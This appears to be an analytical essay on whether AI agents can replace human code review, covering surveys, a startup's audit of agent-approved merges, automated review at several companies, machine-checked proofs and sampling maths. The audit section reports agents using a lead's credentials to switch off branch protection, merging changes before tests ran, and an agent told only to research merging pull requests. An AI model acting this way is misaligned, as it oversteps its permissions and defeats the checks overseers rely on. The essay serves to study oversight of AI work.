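In *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, Kerner (2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. However, 82% of respondents also said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the 47% figure does not mean that nearly half of organisations release unread code.

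More worryingly, 58% of respondents said they grasp the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, so most have little way of knowing whether partial reading is enough. If one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it, 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable, although that person may not have read any of it.

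CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Its business benefits from the finding that 45% see review capacity as the main bottleneck in delivering software, but less from the finding about partial understanding. The respondents were not a random sample of the industry, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Other surveys differ on how much people check. In a separate report, LeadDev found that 57% of organisations require full manual review of AI-generated code. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* describes a survey by Sonar, another vendor, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust such code, but fewer than half said they review it before committing. Developers usually commit code before a colleague reviews it, so both results could be true. If so, some reviewers probably assume the author has read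 the code when they are the first to read it.

### An audit of 263 merges

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compares GitHub's approval records with transcripts of what agents had done. Manji is the technical lead of a three-engineer team at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how firms protect customers' data, and needed to show that it controlled changes to its product. Its evidence was a GitHub rule that someone other than the author had to approve each change to the main code, and that required tests had to pass.

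Manji ran many sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code in parallel, and they acted through Manji's GitHub account. One session reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, usually with a script that approved a change only if all its automated checks had passed. GitHub recorded each approval as coming from Manji, the technical lead.

Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main code, not counting routine updates by bots. Every change had passed the tests and had an approval from an account other than its author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. At least 57 of those 71 also carried signs that an agent had worked on them. These 57 were recorded as one person checking another's work, although an agent had helped write the change and another agent had submitted the approval. By the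 end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product.

Manji had made some of the decisions in those 71 cases and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which, so nobody can now establish who decided. The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but agents had helped with some of those reviews too. One engineer's agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post, after reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff lists the lines that a change adds or removes). A reviewer who mainly checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

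Both engineers said their reviews helped most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One of them ran a new test five times, and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. The same engineer approved two other changes "with one precondition", that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no category for conditional approval, so it counted both as full approvals. The lead's account merged both changes without the fix.

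Agents also merged changes outside the main code and the releases, where the rule did not apply and nothing stopped them. On 14 October, an agent combined a chain of eight pull requests into one by merging the upper seven in 58 seconds. An engineer had approved them all, but each merge changed the next pull request, so six merged with approvals for an earlier version and before tests had started on the new one. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, did get a new approval and a test run before it reached the main code. No one can tell from the records whether the engineer read it as closely as the separate parts.

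Before October, agents had repeatedly used the lead's credentials to switch the protection off for individual merges and then back on. Written instructions were a weak safeguard. Manji's team had told one agent to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. Manji proposes giving agents separate identities, counting only approvals from people, and denying agents access to the protection settings, but had not yet tested these measures.

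This is one company's experience over a short period, written by the person whose account is in question. It shows that an approval record can seem complete without revealing whether a person looked at the output, but not how common this is elsewhere.

### The case for automated review

People who favour less human review point out that it was always partial. Voss cites a 2024 study of five large software projects in which reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without writing a comment. These approvals leave no evidence that the reviewers read the code, though they may have read it. At Anthropic, 16% of pull requests received substantive comments before the company introduced a team of reviewing agents, and 54% did afterwards.

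*The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a stronger argument, from a June 2026 paper by the researcher Monperrus. Monperrus argues that agents can achieve every traditional aim of code review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge in a team, at lower cost. Monperrus also considers requiring people to review agents' code a dead end, because people can't reliably catch its subtle errors. If that is right, requiring a person's approval slows the work and adds little safety.

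*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a working system. Claude writes about 90% of the code in Claude Code and runs the tests before anyone sees a change. A second agent then reviews the change in a fresh context. Several agents search for bugs while others vote on each finding, and a separate pass looks for security problems. Unresolved findings block the merge. A classifier determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, though some parts of the code always need human approval. Anthropic's staff use each new version first, and the company releases it to customers gradually so that it can undo mistakes.

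The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverted changes or incidents. Wang calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. Assigning checks this way is reasonable, and it still allows human review where mistakes would be serious. Willison (2026) reported in July that people still reviewed critical changes to Claude Code.

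Between June and September, the number of merges more than doubled while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and better models or better tests could also explain the improvement. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by 20%. Reverts also include only the faults that somebody noticed.

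In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software developer paddo (2026) objects that every automated reviewer in the process is Claude, so the reviewers can share a blind spot. The developer's own logs contain 51 reviews by another company's model of changes that Claude had already reviewed. Serious bugs turned up in 29 of these reviews, but they came from only about ten changes, and one change accounted for 12 of the 29. Claude decided which findings were real, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The logs therefore can't show how often Claude misses serious bugs, but they include some that the second model caught, such as a refund counted twice.

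The same critique credits Anthropic with two safeguards that the developer's own system lacks. The team turns past incidents into tests of its reviewer and stops the automated review after three rounds. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one pull request had gone through more than fifty rounds overnight.

Some companies have removed the human reviewer from part of their work. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of the company's pull requests merge with no human reviewer. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* repeats Intercom's argument that every past outage came from a change a person had approved. Human approval therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but this doesn't show which method is safer, because if a person had to approve every change at the time, every outage would have come from an approved change.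 Rewind also reports that Intercom reverted 0.53% of backend changes written by AI and 5.39% of those written by people. If people took on the harder tasks, this comparison would favour AI even if the work were equally good.

Optional human review tends to disappear. Atomic Object's *Here’s What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a team that stopped requiring review but agreed to request it for riskier changes. Within a few weeks, most of those agreements had lapsed under pressure to deliver. A rule that the software enforces, such as Anthropic's requirement that a person review certain files, does not depend on anyone making time for it.

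Review also helps people understand the code they are responsible for. Engineered Intelligence's *The Greenfield Privilege* responds to an OpenAI engineer's talk about a million-line project with "0% human code or review". It argues that proposals to drop human review come mainly from companies selling a replacement and from new projects where nobody is teaching anyone. Wang agrees that review serves to build shared understanding as well as to find bugs, but automated bug-finding does only the latter.

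How well tests and monitoring can replace a human reviewer depends on the fault. If a change breaks a button, users complain and the company restores the old version within minutes. If the change lets one customer read another's files, nobody may notice, and restoring the old version does not undo the leak.

### When a proof checker replaces the judge

Mathematics is the clearest case where work no human has read can be trustworthy. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human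 proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the computer-checked version in 24 days.

Nobody has to read these proofs to know that they are valid. A proof checker used as the selector accepts almost no invalid proofs (f is effectively zero), so the precision ceiling is close to 100% even if only one attempt in a million succeeds. The work on finite simple groups also exposed errors, most of them minor, that human reviewers had missed in the published arguments.

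People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The classification of finite simple groups requires much more reading, because its statement lists 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, all of which must be defined correctly. If the definition of one family were so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the checker would still accept its proof. A theorem whose conditions contradict each other is also easy to prove, because nothing can satisfy them. Readers should also look at the unproved assumptions a proof relies on, which a checker such as Lean can list.

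The same division of labour can work for some software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A reader can tell from those qualifications what the proof doesn't cover and still needs testing, such as larger inputs. Most pipelines produce work whose requirements nobody can state this precisely, such as a contract review or a signup page. For that work, the practical alternative to reading everything is to read a sample.

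### What a sample can show

Suppose a share r of a pipeline's outputs is faulty, and a person checks n of them at random. If the person recognises a fault with probability d, then:

Chance of finding no fault = (1 − r × d)^n

If 1% of outputs are faulty and a person who sees every fault checks 20 of them, the person will find no faults 82% of the time (0.99^20). A clean sample of 20 is therefore almost no evidence that faults are that rare. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the person needs to check about 300 outputs and find no faults.

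| Fault rate | Chance that 20 checks find no fault | Clean checks needed to rule out this rate | Same, if the person sees only half the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If one of 300 checked outputs is faulty, the true fault rate could be as high as about 1.6%. Keeping that upper limit at 1% while allowing for one fault requires checking about 470 outputs.

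Small samples are much better for exposing a bad pipeline than for certifying a good one. In the running example, 34% of the accepted answers are wrong. Someone who checked 20 of them would find about seven wrong answers on average, and would find none only about once in 4,000 tries. A team can therefore catch a failing judge in an afternoon, if the person checking can tell right answers from wrong ones.

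The number of checks needed to estimate the fault rate hardly depends on how much the pipeline produces. At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours, whether the pipeline released 10,000 outputs or a million. But checking a sample catches faults only in the outputs checked. If a company releases 30,000 changes with a 1% fault rate and checks 300 of them, about 297 faulty changes go out unchecked.

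The calculation also requires a random sample. Outputs that the judge marked as doubtful are a good place to look for faults, but reading them doesn't reveal the fault rate among outputs it passed with confidence. For the same reason, cases on which the selector abstained should not count towards the sample. Checks from a single day can also mislead, because one bad instruction in a prompt may cause a batch of faults that starts the next day.

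Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an experiment in which a classifier picked out low-risk changes. The company reverted none of the 671 that skipped human review, which it reports as a rate of at most 0.6%, below its safety limit of 1%. It reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time, so the comparison can't show that skipping review made the changes safer, and it can't rule out a small amount of harm. One change did cause an incident. The classifier had rated it high-risk, so it was in neither group, and a person had approved it.

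Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that 500 AI-approved changes at Customer.io caused no incidents in production. The incident rate for such changes could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for a company that merges a few dozen of them a day, but at 30,000 a day there could be up to 180 incidents daily.

Both records count only events that somebody noticed, so d, the share of faults that get noticed, matters more than the number of changes. If only a quarter of the faults in Vercel's experiment led to a revert, the upper limit on the fault rate would be above 2%, twice the company's safety limit. A team can estimate d by planting known faults in a sample and counting how many its reviewers or monitoring catch. Where a single fault could do lasting harm, as with payments or access to private files, somebody has to read each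 change even if the average fault rate is low.
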